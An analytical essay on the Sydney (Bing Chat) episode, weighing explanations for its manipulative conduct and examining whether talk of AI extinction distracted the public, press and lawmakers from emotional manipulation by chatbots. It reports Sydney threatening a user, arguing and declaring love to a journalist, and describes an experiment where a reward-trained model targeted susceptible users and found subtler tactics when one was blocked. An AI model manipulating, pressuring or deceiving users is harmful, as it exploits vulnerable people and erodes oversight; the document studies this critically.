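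Microsoft confirmed that Sydney ran on GPT-4 but has published little about how it further trained the model. Gwern Branwen offers the most detailed theory, a suspicion he shared with Willison that the model never received ChatGPT's training on human ratings. In *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, Willison quotes Branwen's suggestion that OpenAI would not share "the crown jewels of years of user feedback".

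Gwern's evidence, in the comments under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, is good but indirect, because it includes no statement by Microsoft that the company skipped training on ratings. A Microsoft presentation on how the company had made the system safe did not seem to mention such training. OpenAI had reportedly warned that the model needed more training. On 1 March 2023, Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin wrote that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which Gwern took to mean that the earlier ones had not been trained on ratings.

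If Gwern is right, Sydney cannot have learned to manipulate people by seeking their approval. The timing also counts against that explanation. The complaint from India came before the public release, and the Roose conversation came a week after it, which left little time to train on the new users' reactions. Microsoft might have used feedback from its earlier tests, but nobody has reported that it did.

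Sydney's manner is further evidence that it was not trained to win approval. A chatbot trained that way would probably have told the man who asked about Avatar that he was right about the year. One commenter in the same discussion called Sydney's "utter lack of sycophancy" one of its most striking traits. Gwern thought this went too far, since the chatbot was usually polite until somebody started an argument. He suspected that its tone came from conversations Microsoft had used to train earlier chatbots, such as Xiaoice, which was popular with young people in China. That is a guess, but it would help to explain why a search engine's chatbot sounded jealous and immature.

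Persona drift fits the Roose conversation much better. Roose asked the chatbot to reflect on its hidden self and encouraged it to confide in him, and those are the kinds of message that pulled models away from the assistant persona. His practical request for help buying a rake interrupted the declarations of love, though they returned in the last exchange of the night. Sydney also answered a practical question about programming languages, but then went straight back to declaring its love.

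Copying may account for that. Nie and colleagues found that models tend to imitate the style of earlier messages in a conversation. In one test, they hid all emojis from the model that scored the replies, so it could not reward them, but the chatbot's use of emojis still more than doubled during training. The questions Sydney kept repeating to Roose look like the same tendency, with each reply giving the next one more to copy. Parakhin described something similar, saying that a tagging fault confused the model about who had said what in long conversations, so it continued the argument.

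The quarrel about Avatar and the threat to Marvin von Hagen are harder to explain as drift, because the first began with a question about cinema times and the second apparently came at the start of a conversation. But a chatbot with little training in the assistant's role might leave it with little prompting. The best explanation is therefore that Microsoft had not trained the model well enough to stay in that role, and that long, emotional conversations made it more likely to leave it. Outsiders cannot test this, because they have no access to the model's activations.

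### One technical problem or two

Williams and colleagues present their experiment as an example of how alignment can fail in general. Any system trained to maximise a signal can gain by influencing its source, which is a person when the signal is a thumbs up. On this view, manipulating users is itself an alignment failure, and the manipulation and catastrophe readings describe the same fault in systems of different power. The experiment gives this view some support, because the model behaved well with nearly everyone, passed the standard tests, and found a subtler tactic when the researchers blocked one. A more capable system that did the same would be very hard to control.

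Google already tests for manipulation as part of its work on severe risks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends results from the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on such risks. The tests measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics change what people believe and do. The tests cover public policy, finance and health, but not companionship, so treating manipulation as a safety problem does not guarantee that anyone will study its effect on lonely people.

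The convergence is only partial, though. The conversations in the experiment ran to one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm did not grow much. A model can learn which users to flatter without learning to make long plans or resist being switched off, the kind of goal-directed behaviour Benjamin Hilton feared and did not find in Sydney. Learning to influence people for a reward is the mechanism closest to that fear, but it is also the one that fits Sydney worst. Sydney is better evidence of a different control problem, which is that companies struggle to keep a chatbot in character.

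The two mechanisms also need different remedies. Activation capping keeps a model close to its usual character, so if training on approval has made that character flattering, capping would presumably preserve the flattery.

Others would attribute the manipulation to the company's choices. A chatbot's makers and its users may want different things. If a company wants people to keep talking, a companion that makes them feel guilty for leaving is already aligned with its maker, and aligning it better in this sense would only make it more effective. This is Klein's question of whom the machine serves. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes how "preference laundering" could make the conflict hard to see. A chatbot that knows someone well could gradually shift their wishes in a profitable direction and then appear to be giving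 them what they want.

How a company responds when it learns of the behaviour is a fair test of which explanation applies. Microsoft limited Sydney's conversations the day after Roose's column appeared, even though this annoyed many users. It clearly did not want a chatbot that attacked people's marriages, so in this case both readings point to an alignment failure. Billie's behaviour, by contrast, was within Meta's rules, so making Billie follow them more faithfully would not have saved Wongbandue. The behaviour continued for months after his death.

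The model that singled out 2 users in 100 falls between these cases. Hardly any company would want its model to help a gambler steal medicine, so the behaviour would be an alignment failure. But the company's satisfaction scores would rise slightly and its safety tests would look normal. To find the problem, it would have to search the conversations of its most susceptible users, and how much effort to put into that search is a business decision.

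## Whether talk of doom drew attention away from manipulation

The claim that talk of doom distracts from other harms became common in the spring and summer of 2023, usually about AI in general rather than chatbots. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published in Noema that year, warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract "regulators, the public and other AI researchers" from more pressing risks, including manipulation, disinformation, mass surveillance and military misuse.

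In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the stronger accusation that AI companies deflect damaging evidence by flooding the debate with possible future risks. Cigarette companies in the 1950s did it by asking for more research. Even if he is right about the AI companies' motives, he still has to show that the strategy worked.

Distraction could mean that the public worried less about present harms, that journalists neglected them, or that lawmakers acted on them later than they otherwise would have. One can happen without the others, since voters can worry about a harm while parliament does nothing about it. The evidence on the public comes from experiments and the evidence on the press from counts of articles, but for lawmakers there is little more than a list of dates.

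### What people worry about after reading about extinction

The best evidence on the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). It reports three survey experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. All were American except 1,500 British participants in the second experiment. Each treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for every topic.

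The participants then rated existential and immediate risks. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If those headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, they should have lowered the ratings of those harms.

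| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Significant after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
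| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the distraction claim predicts. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. The larger third study did not replicate this. Its margin of error, calculated from the published figures, is roughly 0.3 points either way, so it could have missed a drop of up to about 0.2 points out of 10 but probably not one of 0.4. In every group, including the control group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

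This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but much weaker evidence about Sydney. The headlines were about AI in general, and the immediate harms that participants found most pressing were ethical issues, bias, misinformation and job losses, not emotional manipulation by chatbots. Participants also read the headlines and answered the questions in a single survey, while the distraction claim is about months of coverage.

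Ratings are also a weak measure of attention because a person can give both extinction and manipulation ten out of ten, even though time spent reading about one is time not spent reading about the other. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people in the first two studies to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but the results in the article are mostly ratings.

Researchers could test the distraction claim directly by presenting the Sydney story to some readers as a warning about machines escaping control and to others as a warning about lonely users, then asking both groups what they wanted done about companion chatbots. Nobody appears to have run such a test or repeated the original experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still cites Hoes and Gilardi as the evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves the question open for institutions,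 where agendas, funding and expertise may matter more than individual opinions.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children did most to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did least. The researchers work for advocacy and policy organisations and wanted to find effective messages, so they did not test whether one worry displaces another. But it would be surprising if the least effective message had crowded out the others.

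### What the press covered

Nobody appears to have published a content analysis that counts how many stories about Sydney warned of manipulation and how many warned of catastrophe. Individual articles show only that readers could find the warning about manipulation early on. Roose put that warning ahead of his fear that AI might act dangerously by itself. Olson wrote about the danger to users when, by her own account, the new Bing was less than a week old.

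Headlines may have given a different impression from the articles under them. AllSides' *Bing's New AI Bot Issues Strange Responses, Threats to Journalists* compared outlets across the political spectrum and concluded that they had reported the disturbing replies while treating them as somewhat unsurprising. The headline it features from the right says that the chatbot wanted to be alive, steal nuclear codes and create a deadly virus. The New York Times gave its story the headline "I Want to Be Alive", which CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* lists as an example of hyperbole.

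*Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024), a linguistic study of the Roose transcript, divides the conversation into two acts. Both headlines come from the first act and leave out the second, in which the chatbot declares its love. Two headlines are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how an editor could choose the most frightening lines in the transcript and miss the best evidence of manipulation.

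However, a story about a chatbot that wants to be alive is about sentience, and not necessarily about extinction. Experts who complained about the coverage in 2023 often objected to talk of sentience. Jenna Burrell, the research director of the institute Data & Society, told CJR that the New York Times story attributed human qualities to a tool. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute said sensational coverage "leads us away from more pressing questions". Burrell wanted more reporting on the concentration of money and power, and Simon wanted more on bias, the climate and newsrooms' dependence on technology companies. Neither named emotional manipulation as a neglected subject.

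The timing also limits how much talk of doom could have drawn attention away from manipulation. In *Hallucinating a political future*, Yadlin and Marciano (2024) found 16,600 English-language items about ChatGPT from its first year and looked for the days with the most items.

| Date in 2023 | Items that day | Main story |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 153 | Google's announcement of its chatbot, Bard |
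| 2 May | 155 | The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of AI's dangers |
| 16 May | 171 | The testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the US Congress |

None of the three peaks was about Sydney, although the search would have missed stories that mentioned only Bing. Warnings about AI dominated at least one of the peaks in May, more than two months after the Roose conversation, so they cannot have drawn journalists away from the first reports on Sydney. They could only have discouraged follow-up reporting, such as an investigation of what similar chatbots were doing to people who had not tried to provoke them.

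La Libre reported the Belgian death on 28 March 2023, less than a week after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. If talk of doom ever pushed manipulation out of the news, the effect should be visible in that fortnight, but nobody appears to have compared coverage of the letter and the death.

When journalists wrote about manipulation, they often meant political manipulation, not the emotional manipulation of users. The fears that Yadlin and Marciano found in 294 items from the three peak days centred on politics, including propaganda and the deepening of existing divisions, so a reader who often saw the word "manipulation" that spring could have associated it only with elections.

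Two larger studies examined press coverage of AI as a whole. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), a study of 5,846 articles, found that coverage became more cautious and even alarmist after ChatGPT's release, with a larger share of it about dangers. Those dangers were not necessarily existential. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, by the harms they reported. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of the articles, and cognitive risks, which include mental and emotional harm, appeared in 14.2 percent. About half reported societal risks, mainly economic harm and political deception.

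The same three researchers got a less reassuring result in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which sorted articles from six countries into a different set of categories. Risks of human-computer interaction, which include over-reliance, unsafe use and the loss of human agency, came last at 9.3 percent. Safety failures and limitations of AI systems appeared in 20 percent of the American articles, but that category includes chatbots with weak guardrails as well as machines that annihilate humanity, so it doesn't measure talk of doom either.

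Neither set of categories covers what Sydney did. The 27-country study put a report that Replika's chatbot had encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail to kill the Queen under content safety risks, along with child abuse material and instructions for biological weapons. Its cognitive risks included unrealistic images of bodies and the loss of human creativity. The researchers also could not collect most paywalled articles, probably including Roose's. Their figures are evidence against the idea that extinction dominated newspaper coverage, but they can't show how often readers came across warnings about emotional manipulation.

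Manipulation also competed for attention with subjects other than extinction. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that leading companies and technical researchers overlooked addiction and the loss of skills while attending to discrimination, harmful content, malicious use and misinformation. Most of those topics are also present harms. If its account is right, even people with little interest in extinction neglected dependence on chatbots.

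The most direct attempt to measure attention is a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) draws on it to conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. Grunewald looked at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates and grants to their organisations. He found no general decline when interest in extinction rose in spring 2023, with copyright as a possible exception, though he considered each kind of evidence weak on its own. His searches covered subjects such as algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons, so they don't show whether interest in emotional manipulation fell. That interest may have been too low beforehand to fall much.

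### What regulators and lawmakers did

The table lists the main official steps and the 2023 statement on extinction, which was unofficial but did much to set the agenda. The last column compares each with what Sydney did.

| Date | Step | Conduct seen in Sydney that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2023 | Italy's data protection authority stops Replika from using Italians' personal data | None directly, though its reasons mention replies unsuitable for vulnerable people |
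| 1 May 2023 | Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warn companies about manipulative chatbots | Emotional pressure, if it steers consumers into harmful decisions |
| 30 May 2023 | AI scientists and executives call extinction a global priority | None |
| 30 October 2023 | US executive order on AI | None specifically |
| 1–2 November 2023 | UK summit on AI safety | None specifically |
| 2 February 2025 | The EU's ban on harmful manipulation by AI begins to apply | Guilt, love-bombing and deception, if significant harm is likely |
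| 11 September 2025 | The FTC demands information from seven companies about companion chatbots | None, because it is an inquiry and not a rule |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, in force from January 2026 | Misleading a user into thinking it is human |

The earliest entry fits poorly with the distraction claim. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued its urgent order against Replika's maker, Luka, five days before Microsoft released the new Bing. The next day, Pollina and Coulter (2023) reported in *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* that the order cited risks to "minors and emotionally fragile people". At least one regulator had therefore identified the vulnerable users that Sydney's critics would soon write about, and had done so before the rush of warnings about extinction.

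But the Garante had to use data protection law. *Italian DPA Clamps Down on ‘Replika’, An AI Conversational Agent* describes the product as a virtual friend that users could set up as a friend, partner or mentor. The order stopped Luka, the company behind it, from processing the data of users in Italy, but did not forbid the chatbot to make them feel guilty. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka five million euros. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”*, lists the failings as the lack of an identified legal basis for using the data, an inadequate privacy policy and, until the order, no check on users' ages. A companion app could fix all these faults and still send its users jealous messages. The authority also opened a new inquiry into how Luka trained its model, according to the Garante's *AI: Il Garante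 sanziona la società che gestisce il chatbot “Replika”*, and the company challenged the decision in court.

Regulation is slow even when no other issue draws attention away. More than two years passed between the order and the fine, in a case that began before most politicians had heard of existential risk. The EU's ban on manipulation took longer. The European Commission proposed a version in April 2021, nearly two years before Sydney, and the ban did not apply until February 2025.

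American officials noticed manipulation early but had no special law against it. FTC staff warned in March 2023 about fraud using chatbots and cloned voices. On 1 May, while the memory of Sydney was fresh, they published a second warning, about chatbots that win people's trust and then unfairly or deceptively steer them into harmful decisions. This was close to Ezra Klein's worry about advertising. Yadlin and Marciano found 155 items from the next day, mainly about Hinton. That could be seen as an example of talk of doom drawing attention away from manipulation, but a staff warning about consumer law would have been unlikely to lead the news in any week.

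The warning would also have been hard to apply to Sydney. American consumer law deals with unfair and deceptive practices in commerce, and Sydney was not trying to get Roose to buy anything. The EU's ban fits better because it covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour. But it applies only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Roose only lost some sleep, so a prosecutor would have had to argue that the same messages were likely to cause significant harm to someone else.

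California's SB 243 was among the first American laws written for companion chatbots. An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours and protect them from sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires regular notices and a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts.

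These rules address the deaths much more than Sydney's behavior. A procedure for suicidal thoughts might have changed Eliza's last conversation with the Belgian man, and a clear notice might have helped Thongbue Wongbandue. Neither would have stopped a chatbot from telling a man that he did not love his wife. SB 243 might not have applied to Bing, because it covers systems that can sustain a relationship across several conversations, and Sydney lost the conversation whenever a user started a new one.

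### The case that lawmakers were distracted

The UK summit in November 2023 is the best evidence that talk of extinction shaped an official agenda. Of its four round tables on risks, three covered misuse of the most advanced systems, unpredictable leaps in their abilities, and loss of control. Only one covered AI's effects on society, such as those on democracy and equality. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible in this way.

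The British organisers said that existing international and national processes were the better place to deal with present harms. That was reasonable if those processes were dealing with them. They were addressing bias and privacy, at least to some extent, but hardly anyone outside Italy had started to address chatbots that form intimate relationships with their users.

The American executive order, issued two days before the summit, is evidence against the idea that fear of extinction crowded out present harms in general. It required companies to report on their most powerful models, but it also dealt with fraud, discrimination, privacy and workers' jobs. It was the largest American policy document on AI that year, so any general crowding out should have shown up there. The order contained no rules on emotional manipulation, but it is hard to attribute this to fear of extinction when it covered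 so many other present harms.

California allows a closer comparison, because its legislators considered both subjects. A bill on catastrophic risks, SB 1047, came before them in February 2024, almost a year before SB 243. SB 1047 did not stop the legislature from passing laws on deepfakes and other present harms in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He signed a milder law on catastrophic risks, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 and SB 243 two weeks later, so concern about catastrophe did not keep the legislature from acting on the other subject.

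Warnings about catastrophe sometimes even brought manipulation to lawmakers' attention. Stuart Russell's Senate testimony, for example, covered both extinction and users' dependence on Replika.

### Other reasons for the delay

American lawmakers mostly acted after they could cite a victim. State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her son, and Garcia campaigned for the bill. The FTC opened its inquiry about four weeks after Horwitz's report on Meta's chatbots and about two weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. In 2023, a legislator who wanted to regulate companion chatbots could have cited Roose, who was not harmed, and some Replika users who were upset because the company had made the chatbot less affectionate.

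This explanation is incomplete, since the Belgian man's death and Chail's crossbow case were both public in 2023. But the Belgian man was anonymous and used a little-known app, few people wanted to describe Chail, a defendant, as a victim, and neither case provided a parent who could testify before an American committee.

The law was also unsettled. American companies can challenge a rule that bars chatbots from declaring love on the grounds that it limits free speech, and it was unclear whether the law on defective products applied to an app that produces conversation. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but the case settled before an appeal court could decide. Legislators who wanted a law to withstand a court challenge had good reason to require notices and safety procedures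 instead, which may be why the new rules do not cover most of what Sydney did.

Technology groups also lobbied against a tougher bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other dangers. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, saying it was so broad that it might amount to a ban on children's use of such products. The veto did more to limit the rules on emotional manipulation than any discussion of extinction that anyone has pointed to.

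Much of the industry had fought SB 1047 too, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that talk of catastrophe is a corporate strategy. Kayser-Bril could answer that companies gain from talking about future risks and object only when somebody tries to turn the talk into law. That answer is consistent and may be correct. But if it is, lobbying was the main cause of the delay, and lobbying would have hindered rules on companion chatbots whether or not anybody was discussing extinction.

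### Why the dates cannot settle it

The dates in the table fit two incompatible explanations equally well. One is that officials became aware of emotional manipulation because of Sydney, but the warnings of May 2023 shifted their attention to extinction, and they returned to manipulation only after children had died. The other is that few officials thought a rude search engine called for a new law, and that officials acted about as quickly as they usually do once grieving parents came forward.

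To tell whether talk of extinction drew attention away from manipulation, we would need to know what lawmakers would have done in 2023 and 2024 without it. The timing of events doesn't show this, particularly because the success of ChatGPT drove interest in every kind of AI risk at once. Talk of extinction may have taken time away from manipulation. It may also have persuaded politicians that AI was important enough to hold hearings on, where they learned about manipulation. In that case, the rules on companion chatbots came sooner because of it.

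Better evidence would come from inside the institutions. An early draft of a summit agenda or a bill might show that somebody removed companion chatbots to make room for extinction. Grant records might show that a funder dropped research on emotional dependence for the same reason. Researchers could also compare countries where politicians often discussed extinction with similar countries where they didn't, and see which regulated companion chatbots first. Italy's early order is only one case, and the Italian authority was enforcing a data protection law that had applied since 2018.
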